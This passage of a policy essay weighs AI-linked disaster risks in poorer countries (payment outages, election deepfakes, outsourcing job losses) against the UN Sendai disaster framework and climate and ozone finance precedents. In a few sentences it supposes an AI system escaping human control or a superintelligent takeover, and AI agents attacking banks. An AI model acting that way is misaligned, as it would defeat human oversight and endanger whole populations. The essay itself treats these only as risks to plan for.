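Public order is the hardest step to predict, and there is no formula for how many riots 896,000 anxious households would produce. Nigeria offers some evidence. In early 2023, its central bank withdrew old banknotes faster than it supplied new ones, and within weeks crowds had attacked bank branches in several cities. No cyberattack was involved, but people could see that their money existed and that the bank would not give it to them, as they would in a payment outage. The outcome probably depends a good deal on whether people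 believe officials who promise that the money is safe, and they are less likely to do so if banks have called an attack "maintenance".

The example also shows that money would help most if spent on offline payments. If these worked as well as the richer country's, the weaker country's total would fall by 70 percent, to about 1.27 million household-days. A central bank could arrange that in a few years, whereas raising the amount poor families can save might take a generation. The New Statesman recommends an offline fallback for essential payments at every institution and a yearly national exercise.

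Even in the weaker country, a week without electronic payments would probably kill few people, mostly those who needed medicine or treatment and could not pay for it. The earlier comparison of two ways to spend $1 billion assumed a regional disaster with 2 million deaths, and neither Ghana's experience nor this example supports a toll anywhere near that. To kill that many people, an attack would have to close hospitals, ports and power stations for months, or strike during a famine or a war.

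Suppose an attack killed 20,000 people instead. With the same 1 in 10 chance, a programme that prevented a tenth of the deaths would save 200 lives in expectation, compared with 8,200 if the same money went to reducing extinction risk. But smaller attacks could be much more frequent. If ten struck in a decade, each with 20,000 deaths, the programme would again save 20,000 lives. The case for spending on fragile states may therefore depend on frequent, moderate disasters rather than one enormous one.

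### False stories in divided elections

An AI-driven shock can be an outage that stops people from paying each other, or it can be disinformation, the deliberate spread of falsehoods, which can make people fear each other. Disinformation does most damage where voters already expect the other side to cheat or attack. Kenya shows why the surrounding institutions matter. After the disputed election of December 2007, violence largely along ethnic lines killed more than 1,000 people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. Text messages and radio broadcasts made without AI had helped to spread hatred.

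Segun and colleagues recount that disinformation again inflamed ethnic tension around Kenya's 2022 election. The loser rejected the close result and challenged it in the Supreme Court, but the judges upheld it and the country stayed largely peaceful. There was far less violence than in 2007, even though the technology for spreading lies had improved. This was partly because the losing side was willing to use the courts, and partly because the earlier killing had pushed leaders to make political deals.

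More recent evidence does not clearly show that AI has caused an election disaster. In May 2025, false reports of a coup in Côte d'Ivoire spread widely online, but the government denied them and no coup or mass violence followed. Tanzania's election that October did end in violence that apparently killed hundreds of people, according to the UN human rights office, but the main cause was political. The authorities had kept the leading opposition candidates off the ballot, and security forces fired on protesters.

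Governments can also cause harm in the name of fighting disinformation. Two days before the January 2026 presidential election, Uganda's communications regulator ordered phone companies to suspend public internet access, citing misinformation as one reason. A shutdown blocks accurate reporting as well as false claims. It also disables banking apps, so a government trying to stop rumours may itself cause a payment outage.

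Cheaper and more convincing forgeries could still make the next crisis worse. A fake recording of a candidate ordering an attack might set off violence before anyone could disprove it, especially if it is in a language few fact-checkers speak. Kenya's election in August 2027 will be one test of this forecast. The record so far suggests that funding trusted courts and election officials may prevent more deaths than funding deepfake detection.

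### The loss of outsourced service jobs

Job losses would cause damage more slowly. The Philippines has the most to lose. Its outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned some $38 billion, much of it from American companies. Those earnings supply dollars the country needs to import fuel and medicine. If AI took over the work, workers would lose their wages and importers would find dollars harder to get.

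The forecast has been wrong before, or at least early. The press report that Singh and Vale cite suggested that bots might take over much more of the work by the end of 2021, but Philippine outsourcing employment kept growing for several years after that. AI has improved greatly since then, so past growth is a poor guide to the next five years. Still, that growth is a good reason to ask for employment figures before treating mass unemployment as an observed harm.

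A foreign company can easily end the income of workers in poorer countries. In March 2024, the American company Scale AI closed its data-labelling platform Remotasks to workers in Kenya with little warning. As far as anyone knows, the company had not replaced them with machines, but their position would be the same if it had, because many had no contract, notice period or unemployment insurance.

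Suppose AI eliminated a fifth of Kenya's almost 2 million digital jobs over five years. Almost 400,000 people would lose their jobs, about 80,000 a year, and many of them would be supporting relatives. Some would find other work, some of which cheaper AI might create. Unlike Ghana's central bank, officials would have no particular date on which to declare an emergency, and the government would lose tax revenue just as more people needed help. The Philippines and Kenya at least have time to prepare, unlike a country whose payments stop overnight.

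### Which harms cross borders

Ghana's outage appears to have stayed mostly in Ghana, partly because the sums involved are small by global standards. The affected channels carry $7.7 billion a month, a large sum for Ghana, but Fedwire, the US central bank's main payment system, moves that much in a few minutes.

Stolen money crosses borders more easily than financial collapse does. In 2016, criminals took $81 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York and sent it to the Philippines. The theft involved three countries, but no payment system failed in any of them. Asiama warned bankers that in Ghana, too, funds could move from a payment company to a bank or a wallet and then into cryptocurrency within a weekend. Police forces therefore have to cooperate across borders even when the outage is local.

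An outage itself is most likely to spread through shared equipment. In March 2024, damage to undersea cables disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries at once, including Ghana. Banks could also spread an outage. Stanbic belongs to a South African group and Access Bank to a Nigerian one, and a flaw in software used throughout such a group could affect customers in many countries. But this would be one failure in several places, and how badly people suffered in each country would depend on its own fallback.

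A shock can disrupt remittances, the money that migrants send home, both into and out of Ghana. A nurse in London may be unable to get money to her mother in Kumasi. Labourers from Burkina Faso who work in Ghana may be unable to send money for food to their families, whose country is already at war with armed groups. The second case is more worrying because the harm passes from a fairly stable country to people with less to fall back on. A delay of a few days would do limited damage, but if a migrant lost their job, their household could lose most of its income.

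Years without work might make people emigrate, though a one-week outage is unlikely to. Many of those who leave would probably go to a city or a neighbouring country before trying to reach Europe. Violence displaces people faster, and it can also cut off supplies to countries outside the conflict. When fighting blocked the roads and railway from the Kenyan port of Mombasa in early 2008, Uganda and Rwanda ran short of fuel.

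In each of these cases, the people harmed or at risk across the border were mainly neighbours and relatives, many of them at least as poor as the people first affected. This strengthens the case for regional reserves of cash, fuel and medicine, but gives much less support to the claim that a breakdown in a weak state could grow into a global catastrophe.

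## Whether the UN disaster framework can rank AI risks

If an AI-driven outage mainly harms one country and its neighbours, governments could prepare for it through the system they already use for floods and earthquakes. The core of that system is the Sendai Framework, which 187 countries adopted in Sendai, Japan, in March 2015. Some researchers want governments to use it for the worst AI catastrophes as well. The framework could help governments decide whether to put these catastrophes or more local disasters first only if it covers both and offers a way to compare frequent losses with an event that has never happened.

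### How the framework came to cover technology

The UN declared the 1990s a decade for reducing natural disasters. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025), an international strategy followed in 1999, and 168 states adopted the Hyogo Framework in 2005. The framework covered natural hazards and the technological accidents related to them, such as a chemical leak after an earthquake.

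The Sendai Framework has a broader scope, covering "natural or man-made hazards" and related environmental, technological and biological ones. It applies to disasters of any size, whether frequent or rare, sudden or slow. This wording does not exclude human extinction by AI, and UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) concludes that existential risk and technological hazards both fall within the framework's scope. It singles out AI and biotechnology, and argues that the risks of new technologies are no longer small compared with their benefits.

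This is a fair reading of the clause, but it does not show that governments had extinction in mind in 2015. UNDRR published the study as one of many contributions to a midterm review of the framework. The study's lead author, Maxime Stauffer, works at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation concerned with extinction risks.

The framework is harder to apply to war because the definitions that governments agreed for use with it exclude armed conflict from human-made hazards. If a criminal used AI to shut down a power station, the resulting disaster would fall within the framework's scope, but it might not if an army did the same. In a fragile state with several armed groups, officials may not know whether a criminal or an army was responsible.

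### Four priorities and seven targets

The framework has four "priorities for action": understanding disaster risk, governing it, investing in reducing it, and preparing to respond and rebuild more safely. These are kinds of work, not a ranking of hazards. A government could follow all four while spending its whole budget on cyclones and nothing on cyberattacks.

Governments report their progress on seven global targets through an online monitor. According to UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*, 176 countries had reported by October 2025, but only 87 had reported on every target. The table shows what each target measures and how much of an outage like the one in Ghana it would capture.

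| Target | What it counts | Latest worldwide figure | What a payment outage would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths and missing people per 100,000 | 0.75 a year (2016–2025) | Nothing, unless somebody died |
| B | People affected per 100,000 | 2,449 a year (2016–2025) | People who lost their livelihoods, if anyone counted them |
| C | Direct economic loss relative to global GDP | More than $1 trillion in ten years | Almost nothing, because direct loss means damage to physical assets |
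| D | Damaged infrastructure and interrupted basic services | 1.6 million interruptions in ten years | Some interruptions, if the government counts payments as a basic service |
| E | Countries with strategies for reducing disaster risk | 151 with a national strategy | Nothing |
| F | International support for developing countries | Less than $1 billion in 2025 | Any aid that followed |
| G | Countries with early warning systems for several hazards | 128 | Nothing |

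The targets suit events that damage buildings and kill people. The monitor would leave out most of the harm in the earlier example of a week without electronic payments, since lost wages are an indirect loss.

The figures are also rough. Two of UNDRR's counts of damaged or destroyed facilities cannot both be right as labelled, because it gives 92,947 worldwide for the whole decade but 37,493 a year in the least developed countries alone.

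### Deaths per country and deaths in total

Suppose a cyclone kills 50 people in an island state of 100,000, and floods kill 5,000 in a country of 1.4 billion. The floods are 100 times worse by total deaths, but the cyclone is 140 times worse relative to population, with 50 deaths per 100,000 people compared with 0.36 for the floods.

Rates like these show how heavily disasters fall on some small countries. Small island developing states have 0.5 percent of the world's population but account for 1.6 percent of the disaster deaths that governments reported for 2015 to 2024. Their death rate is 2.80 per 100,000 people a year, nearly four times the world rate of 0.75. Landlocked developing countries, many of them poor, have an even higher rate of 3.36.

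The global target, however, divides all deaths by the whole population instead of using each country's rate, so a death on the island counts the same as a death in the large country. If 1,000 islanders died, one in every 100, the world's total for the decade would rise by only about 0.3 percent. Only someone who looked up the small country's own figure would see its loss. The thresholds for a global catastrophe have the same effect.

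The economic target is less favourable to poor countries, because it measures losses as a share of global GDP. An earthquake in Vanuatu in December 2024 caused losses equal to 65 percent of the country's GDP, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Those losses were less than 0.001 percent of global GDP, and a storm that damaged a few expensive streets in Miami could easily count for more.

None of these measures can count a disaster that has not happened. In the earlier worked example, AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction within a decade. That averages 10 expected deaths per 100,000 people a year, about 13 times the rate for all the disasters in the monitor. Because governments report only deaths that have occurred, they would enter zero for AI extinction every year before it happened, and nobody would be alive to report it afterward. The measures would, however, record ten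 cyberattacks that each killed 20,000 people, which would raise the decade's reported deaths by more than half.

The UN's headline disaster figures can leave out even a catastrophe that has already happened. UNDRR says that the death rate fell by 65 percent between 2005–2014 and 2016–2025, and that disasters killed an average of 37,900 people a year in the later period, but these figures exclude COVID-19. Estimates of the pandemic's death toll range from 6 to 20 million, or 16 to 53 times the toll of all the decade's other disasters combined. It makes sense to track the pandemic separately, because including it would hide any progress on floods. But officials who judge their success by a figure that excludes the decade's worst event have little reason to spend money preparing for the next one.

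### The 2023 survey of hazards that could escalate

In 2020, UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC), which represents scientific organisations, listed 302 hazards relevant to the framework. Stauffer and colleagues then surveyed specialists in groups linked to UNDRR to find out which of these hazards could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 of the responses and picked out the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most.

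Four of the ten were technological: nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and weaknesses in internet-connected devices. Three were biological: deadly pandemics, resistance to antimicrobial drugs, and harmful algal blooms. The others were volcanic gases, war between states, and the environmental damage that war causes.

Agreement here meant the share of respondents who thought a hazard could escalate, among those who gave a view on it. War between states scored 100 percent because 26 respondents said it could escalate and none said it could not. Flash floods scored only 49 percent, although more respondents said they could escalate (38, with 39 disagreeing). Only about a tenth of the 254 respondents gave a view on war. The researchers excluded hazards with fewer than five responses.

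The method identifies hazards that specialists rarely disagree about. It doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it would kill, and Stauffer and colleagues say the order of the ten hazards means nothing. Nuclear winter, which they say might starve up to 5 billion people, is on the same list as algal blooms, which mostly kill fish and poison seafood. A minister could use the list to decide which hazards to study, but not how to divide a budget among them.

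Respondents also named climate change and AI, two dangers missing from the list of 302. Stauffer and colleagues call AI a "transformative process" because it can change other hazards as well as exposure and vulnerability. For example, someone could use it to design a deadlier pathogen, or a government could put it in charge of a power grid. So they suggested that a revision of the list take their finding into account.

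Treating AI as something that alters other hazards helps governments compare AI safeguards with other protections. Suppose a health ministry puts the yearly chance of a severe pandemic at 2 percent without AI and 2.5 percent with it. AI then accounts for a fifth of the pandemic risk, and the ministry can compare the cost of safeguards on AI models with the cost of laboratories or vaccines. This works for misuse and for many accidents, but not for an AI system that escapes human control, because there is no older hazard for it to make worse. Stauffer and colleagues also describe AI as an existential risk "in and of itself", but they do not explain where that risk would go on a list of hazards.

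The study came partly from the research community that Cremer and Kemp criticise. The Simon Institute paid for the survey and the literature review, and four of the study's seven authors worked there or at Cambridge's centre for existential risk. These ties may have influenced the questions, but the survey found its respondents through disaster networks, so the complaint that AI was missing did not come only from people who already prioritised extinction risks.

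### What changed in the 2025 list

UNDRR and the ISC published the revision in 2025, with work from 330 authors and reviewers. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) names all 281 hazards, and none of the names refers to AI. Climate change is not listed either, although heatwaves and sea level rise are. The additions include space debris and tunnel failure.

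The omission follows from the rules for the list. As UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) explains, the compilers left out underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change, and complex human activities that they could not reduce to one hazard or a few. A hazard also had to meet three conditions:

- It could affect a community.
- People could measure where and when it occurs.
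- Measures were available both to prevent it and to respond to it.

A phishing attack meets all three conditions. Kasirzadeh's slow accumulation of AI harms might not meet the second, because it has no clear date or place. A takeover by a superintelligent AI would fail the third, since there is no known response to a disaster that leaves no survivors, and researchers disagree about whether anyone yet knows how to prevent such a takeover. The conditions were a sensible way to keep the list usable, but they exclude the danger that matters most to people who put extinction first.

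The revision did bring the cyber hazards closer to the way attacks now happen. Internet-connected devices, one of the ten hazards in the 2023 survey, lost their separate entry when the compilers reorganised it and four others into denial of service, attacks through suppliers, prolonged covert intrusion, and tricking people into giving up access. The worm that disabled substations in the earlier example would fit under malware or attacks through suppliers, and the blackout it caused has a separate entry.

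Governments use these names when they report losses. If AI agents did attack Ghana's banks, officials would probably record the attack as "malware" or "denial of service", and nobody could later add up how much damage AI had done. An extra box on the form for whether AI played a part would be easy to add and would solve some of this. Officials would still have to find out whether it did, and Ghana's investigators had not publicly established this by early December 2026.

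UNDRR and ISC recommend that the next revision of the hazard list look harder for emerging hazards. They also acknowledge a larger gap: nobody has done comparable work to standardise exposure and vulnerability. If poverty and weak institutions explain most disaster deaths, the list covers the less important part of the problem. A statistical framework that the UN endorsed in March 2026 should help. It gives governments a common way to measure exposure, vulnerability and coping capacity as well as direct damage, according to Scoop's *UN Endorses First-Ever Global Statistical Framework To Measure Disaster Risk And Impacts*.

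### What the framework does well

The best argument for using the framework is that poorer countries already take part in it. The UN counted 118 countries absent from the major discussions on governing AI, while most of the world's governments report to the disaster monitor. The number with a national strategy for reducing disaster risk has risen from 56 in 2015 to 151, and 121 also report on local strategies. These plans and the officials who know them would be useful in a long power cut, whether or not AI caused it.

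It is hard to establish whether efforts to reduce disaster risk save lives. UNDRR's *Annual Report 2025* says that their benefits in high-risk, low-income countries regularly exceed ten times their costs, and that mortality is six times lower in countries with comprehensive early warning. But countries with good warning systems also tend to be richer and have stronger buildings, so the warnings cannot explain the whole difference. Part of the fall in the worldwide disaster death rate may also be luck, because the earlier decade used for comparison included the Haitian earthquake and a cyclone that killed more than 100,000 people in Myanmar.

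Other results are worse. The rate of people affected doubled between the two decades, though fuller reporting may explain some of the increase. UNDRR's *United Nations Senior Leaders call for stronger joint action* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Kamal Kishore, acknowledged at a July 2026 meeting that the world is off track on people affected, economic losses and infrastructure. Officials at the meeting also discussed how to protect disaster risk reduction from funding cuts. A new duty to prepare for rogue AI would compete with flood warnings for the same staff.

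### Unprecedented hazards and the people who create them

Stauffer and colleagues find that governments have built their systems for events with "known frequency and manageable severity". The UN framework's scope clause includes rare disasters, but a ministry can plan for a flood because it has records of earlier floods and can expect outside help while the rest of the world is still functioning. In the worst AI scenarios, it would have no such records and could not expect outside help. Even much smaller disasters have overwhelmed governments. Hurricane Katrina did so in the United States in 2005, and slow responses in West Africa let the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016 grow to more than 28,000 cases.

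Their remedy is to concentrate on the hazards most likely to escalate, and they argue that planning for realistic worst cases makes societies more resilient to all disasters, including common ones. This argument is plausible for pandemics, because a hospital with spare beds and trained staff can use them in any outbreak. It is much weaker for AI, because research on controlling superintelligent systems would not keep a port open during a common disaster. They also suggest that central parts of government take charge of the worst cases so that disaster agencies don't have to. If governments followed that advice, the people who run the Sendai Framework in most countries would do little work on extinction risk.

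The framework is also voluntary, and it gives the main responsibility to the state where people are in danger. This makes sense for an earthquake, which nobody causes. But if a model from a Californian company helped criminals close hospitals in Zambia, the framework would expect Zambia to have had a strategy, a warning system and a backup, and to report the losses. It would not oblige the company to test its model, or the United States to make it do so. The framework aims to prevent new risk as well as reduce existing risk, but none of its targets measures the risk that a country or company creates for others. Malm's criticism that the older disaster models took the hazard as given therefore applies to the framework too.

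### After 2030

The framework ends in 2030. In its draft *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), IRDR, an international research programme on disaster risk, expects governments to start negotiating a successor in 2027 and notes that the successor will need broad political consensus. IRDR wants more research on emerging risks, extreme hazards and failures that spread from one system to another, and wants researchers to address the inequalities that make some people more vulnerable. On AI, it recommends using the technology to forecast disasters and map risk.

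The UN Development Programme's *Alternative Futures for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2025), which came out of a meeting the agency held with Switzerland, calls for a larger change and urges governments to correct course before and after 2030. Neither document sets out a plan for ranking AI risks. The least ambitious step would be to record AI's role in reported losses and measure how much essential services depend on foreign software. Governments could agree on that without agreeing about the risk of extinction from AI, and it would give fragile states evidence they now lack. A target for risks that companies and states impose on others would matter more, but the countries with the most AI companies would have good reason to resist it. Their objections would be hard to override in a successor framework that needs consensus.

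A separate negotiation may produce binding obligations sooner. The United Nations has called a conference in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 to conclude a treaty on protecting people in disasters. The treaty would build on draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2016, which would oblige every state to reduce the risk of disasters, including through legislation. A government could read that as a duty to regulate the AI companies on its territory. But the articles mainly concern how a state protects people within its own borders and accepts outside help, so Zambia probably could not use them against the country where the model was built.

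## How climate and ozone policy weighed rich and poor countries' risks

Governments have been arguing since the 1980s about hazards that some countries produce and others suffer. Rich countries emitted most of the greenhouse gases that have warmed the planet, and poorer ones have less money to protect themselves from the effects. A few rich countries also made most of the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, though the damage threatened their own citizens as well. In both cases, negotiators had to decide how much danger was acceptable and who should pay to reduce it, and they did much better on ozone.

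### The price of a life in 1995

In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second major report, which included a chapter reviewing economists' estimates of the damage from global warming. To add deaths to flooded farmland and other losses, the economists had given each death a dollar value that depended on where the person lived. New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995) reported values from $1.5 million for people in the richest countries down to $100,000 in poorer ones, so one death in a rich country could count as much as 15 in a poor one.

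The method was willingness to pay, which American agencies also use to value road safety. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $15 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one death, so economists put the "value of a statistical life" at $1.5 million. If people in a poorer town would pay $1 each for the same protection, the value there would be $100,000.

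David Pearce of University College London, who co-wrote the chapter, called the dispute "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". There is a reasonable argument for his side if a poor country has to pay for its own protection, since spending $1.5 million to prevent one death from warming would be a mistake when a clinic could save many lives for the same money. But most of the emissions came from other countries, and people who have to bear a danger that others create might reasonably ask how much compensation they are due. Their income does not limit that amount.

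The protest began in Berlin in spring 1995, at the first conference of the UN climate treaty. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, alerted developing countries to the figures, according to Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* An Indian statement reproduced by the Global Commons Institute called the cost-benefit method "absurd and discriminatory". Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet* reports that the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work "contained errors" at an IPCC meeting in Geneva that July. Sir Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, told The Independent that the calculations were "ludicrous". Experts quoted there feared that low values for poor people's lives would make warming look less harmful and give governments an excuse to do nothing.

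For example, suppose warming would kill 10,000 people in rich countries and 90,000 in poorer ones, and preventing those deaths would cost $50 billion. The middle row of the table uses an average over the world's population, assuming one person in six lives in a rich country.

| Value of each death | Loss in rich countries | Loss in poorer countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million or $100,000, by country | $15 billion | $9 billion | $24 billion |
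| $333,000 everywhere | $3 billion | $30 billion | $33 billion |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $15 billion | $135 billion | $150 billion |

If a life is valued differently in each country, most of the loss appears to fall on the rich, who suffer a tenth of the deaths. Using either of the equal values for everyone corrects this, but only the highest value justifies spending the $50 billion. Valuing lives equally therefore does not by itself determine how much to spend.

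Accounts of the outcome differ. Global Dashboard says the economists had to redo their analysis and the report came out six months late. According to Times Higher Education, the IPCC kept the chapter but amended the summary to admit that valuing every life equally would have reversed its conclusion. The second account seems more accurate, because the chapter did appear in 1996. Meyer was not satisfied and said that publishing the chapter would "taint the IPCC irreparably and permanently".

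The IPCC later moved towards the critics. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of its 2001 report, describes how to calculate an average value for a risk of death and apply it to every country. The IPCC (2007) recalled that the 2001 report had recommended such averages so as to treat all human beings as equal. This approach, shown in the middle row of the table, removes the discrimination but gives a lower figure than rich governments use for their own citizens. Anyone who puts a price on AI disasters worldwide will have to decide which value to apply to everyone.

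### How 2°C became 1.5°C

The dispute over the value of lives was about adding up losses. Small island states later asked instead what level of warming their countries could survive.

Most governments had settled on a warming limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The figure had circulated since a 1990 study by the Stockholm Environment Institute but became a formal target of UN negotiations only in 2010, according to The Narwhal. At 2°C of warming, a low coral island could lose its reefs, its fresh water and eventually its land.

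At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, spoke for the Alliance of Small Island States, a group of 44 countries. Common Dreams (2015) reports that he called for a warming limit well below 1.5°C, and that the slogan "1.5 to Stay Alive" won support from more than 100 nations, including many in Africa. The South African archbishop Desmond Tutu wrote that a goal of about 2 degrees would "condemn Africa to incineration". The final accord set 2°C as the limit and promised only to consider 1.5°C later.

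That promise led to a formal review in which scientists and governments compared the two limits. The review ended in 2015 and found a significant difference in the risks to small islands, according to Climate Analytics (2018), a research group that has long advised them. The islands could then cite an official finding as well as their own fears.

In Paris that December, the Alliance of Small Island States told delegates that countries' existing pledges were heading for about 3 degrees of warming. The islands wanted a limit of "well below 1.5 degrees", a path towards it, an international mechanism for losses, and more money, according to the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*. The agreement committed countries to "holding" warming to "well below 2°C" but only to "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C, in the wording quoted by The Conversation. Even so, Benjamin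 and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, say that the inclusion of the islands' 1.5°C figure surprised many observers.

Some governments did not want a temperature goal to take up so much of the negotiation. Climate Analytics (2015) reports worries that it might get in the way of a deadline for cutting emissions. Many would have preferred the word "decarbonisation", but oil exporters objected to almost any term containing "carbon". The temperature limit survived partly because it did not mention the fossil fuel industry, which would have to shrink.

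The islands would not have won this result by counting deaths. The alliance's members together have under 1 percent of the world's population, so even if everyone in them died, the toll would be far below the 10 percent that most researchers require for a global catastrophe. The islands argued instead that the world should not accept the disappearance of a country, whatever its size. Several years before Singh and Vale asked who faces an existential risk from AI, countries had partly answered that question for climate change in a treaty.

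The islands also had two practical advantages. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so a small state's objection can delay an agreement. Warming is a single quantity that affects every country, so a limit that protects Tuvalu also protects Bangladesh and Florida, and large countries could support it without giving the islands a special concession.

The Paris Agreement has an article on "loss and damage", the harm that lower emissions and better preparation have not prevented, but poor countries had to concede on compensation. The United States insisted that the accompanying decision say that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The International Court of Justice reopened the question of compensation in July 2025, when it advised that a state might owe reparations if it breaches its climate obligations. But the opinion is not binding,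 and a claimant would have to show that the breach caused its loss.

Countries also choose their own emission targets under the agreement, and nobody can force them to choose targets that would together limit warming to 1.5°C. The average global temperature passed that level in 2024, though this did not formally breach the limit, which refers to warming over 20 to 30 years (Climate Analytics, 2025). In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected that warming would reach about 2.8°C by the end of the century under existing policies, not much lower than the figure that alarmed the island states in Paris. The 1.5°C limit has given campaigners, courts and scientists a standard for judging governments and has probably led to some cuts that a 2°C limit would not have, but it has not yet kept the islands safe.

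### Money to prepare for a warmer world

"Adaptation" means preparing for the effects of warming, for example with sea walls, hardier crops and storm warnings. In the terms of disaster research, it lowers exposure and vulnerability while leaving the hazard alone. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries would need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023 they received about $26 billion from foreign governments and development banks. (The climate treaties' "developing countries" include a few rich ones, such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia.)

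These estimates of need are rough and depend on how much warming occurs and how much protection people want. But they are 12 to 14 times what was provided, and no plausible error would account for a gap that large.

Some of the funds set up for this purpose are tiny by comparison. The Adaptation Fund, which governments created in 2001, tries to raise $300 million a year. It missed that target in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Thwaites 2026, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*). Donors usually make most of their pledges at the yearly UN climate conference. At the 2026 conference in Antalya, Türkiye, they had pledged about $50 million by 17 November, according to *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million* (Lee 2026). That is a sixth of the target and less than a thousandth of what developing countries are expected to need each year.

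Recipients have to repay much of the money from other sources. Eco-Business' *Philippines seeks adaptation grants at COP31* reports that loans made up 88.72 percent of a $1.96 billion portfolio of projects on climate and disaster risk in the Philippines. Electricity sales can repay a loan for a solar farm, but a sea wall earns nothing, so the government has to repay that loan from taxes. A fragile state already in debt distress may not be able to borrow at all.

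Donors have an ordinary reason to prefer cutting emissions to funding adaptation. A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in Kenya helps Germany as much as one avoided in Germany, whereas a storm shelter in Kenya mostly helps Kenyans. The same reasoning would lead a rich government to fund safety tests of frontier AI before a backup of another country's customs system.

### The loss and damage fund

Island states had asked for money to cover climate losses since the early 1990s. Governments agreed to create a fund for these losses in November 2022 and brought it into operation a year later, according to *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage* by the UNFCCC (the UN climate treaty and its secretariat). The fund is meant to help particularly vulnerable developing countries respond to sudden disasters, such as floods, and slow ones, such as rising seas, and contributions to it are voluntary.

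Creating the fund was a real victory, since rich countries had resisted the idea for three decades. The table follows the money since then.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged by 27 contributors, May 2026 | $822 million |
| Covered by signed agreements, May 2026 | $592 million |
| Paid in, May 2026 | $456 million |
| Set aside for the first round of grants, July 2026 | $342 million |
| Requested by developing countries, June 2026 | $2.8 billion |
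| Provisionally set aside for a particular country, October 2026 | $20 million |

The figures for May come from the Loss and Damage Collaboration, a network that follows the fund. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) provides the figures on requests. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) reports the amount set aside in July and a warning that the fund could run out of money by the end of 2027. Hong and Palmuu write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but they take these figures from the fund's own documents.

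Governments sent the fund 176 requests, totalling more than three times everything donors had ever pledged. Staff had processed the first four, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, in time for the fund's board to consider them in July, but the board put off a decision and moved its next regular meeting from October to 15–18 December. It wants a first package with a mixture of projects, and asked for equal treatment of requests still under review. Antigua and Barbuda's representative, Ruleta Camacho-Thomas, said the board was in this position only because it did not have enough money.

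Besides money, safeguards were an obstacle. The World Bank holds the fund's cash, and its agreement with the board requires recipients to meet safeguards equivalent to those of the big development banks. The Bank and the board disagree about how to establish that recipients meet them. According to ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026), governments chose the Bank as host because they were told it would be quicker than building a new institution. In mid-July, the report said the fund had not yet paid "a single cent" to affected communities.

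On 26 August 2026, floods in Nepal killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. Prokerala's *Loss and Damage Fund approves US$20 million for Nepal's flood-hit communities* (2026) puts the cost of recovery at $4.71 billion. Two Nepali ministers wrote to the Loss and Damage Fund five days after the flood. On 22 October the fund's board held its first emergency meeting and set aside $20 million, the first money it had earmarked for any country, according to Jamaica Observer's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million aid for Nepal* (2026). CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) reports that the payment still needed final approval.

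The $20 million promised to Nepal covers about 0.4 percent of the recovery and comes with conditions, as Awale points out in *Not the best climate for climate finance*. But it is the most the board could grant under its own rules, since the UNFCCC gives the range for grants in the start-up phase as $5 million to $20 million. The fund could give that much to about 17 countries before it used up the $342 million.

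The loss and damage fund's director, Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, said in November that it had to go "from being ridiculous to being relevant", according to PINA's *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action* (2026). The conference in Antalya did little to help. Several developing countries asked for a way to pay out quickly after a disaster without an emergency meeting each time. Negotiators removed the explicit request, and the final text also lost a line about the importance of adequate and predictable resources, according to Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026). Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German foundation linked to the Green party, judged in *COP31* (2026) that the conference had failed on both climate finance and fossil fuels. At the end of November, countries hit by disasters were still waiting for money, according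 to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026).

Developing countries won the 1.5°C target in 2015 and the loss and damage fund in 2022, but neither obliged any particular government to pay a particular sum. The fund held $474 million by July 2026 and could improve after a slow start. However, Schalatek (2026), in *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage*, warns that even with good rules it could remain "a largely empty shell".

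### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy it. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

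From the start, the Montreal Protocol let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs per person each year. India and China still stayed out. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, argued that her country had not destroyed the ozone layer and should not have to pay to repair it.

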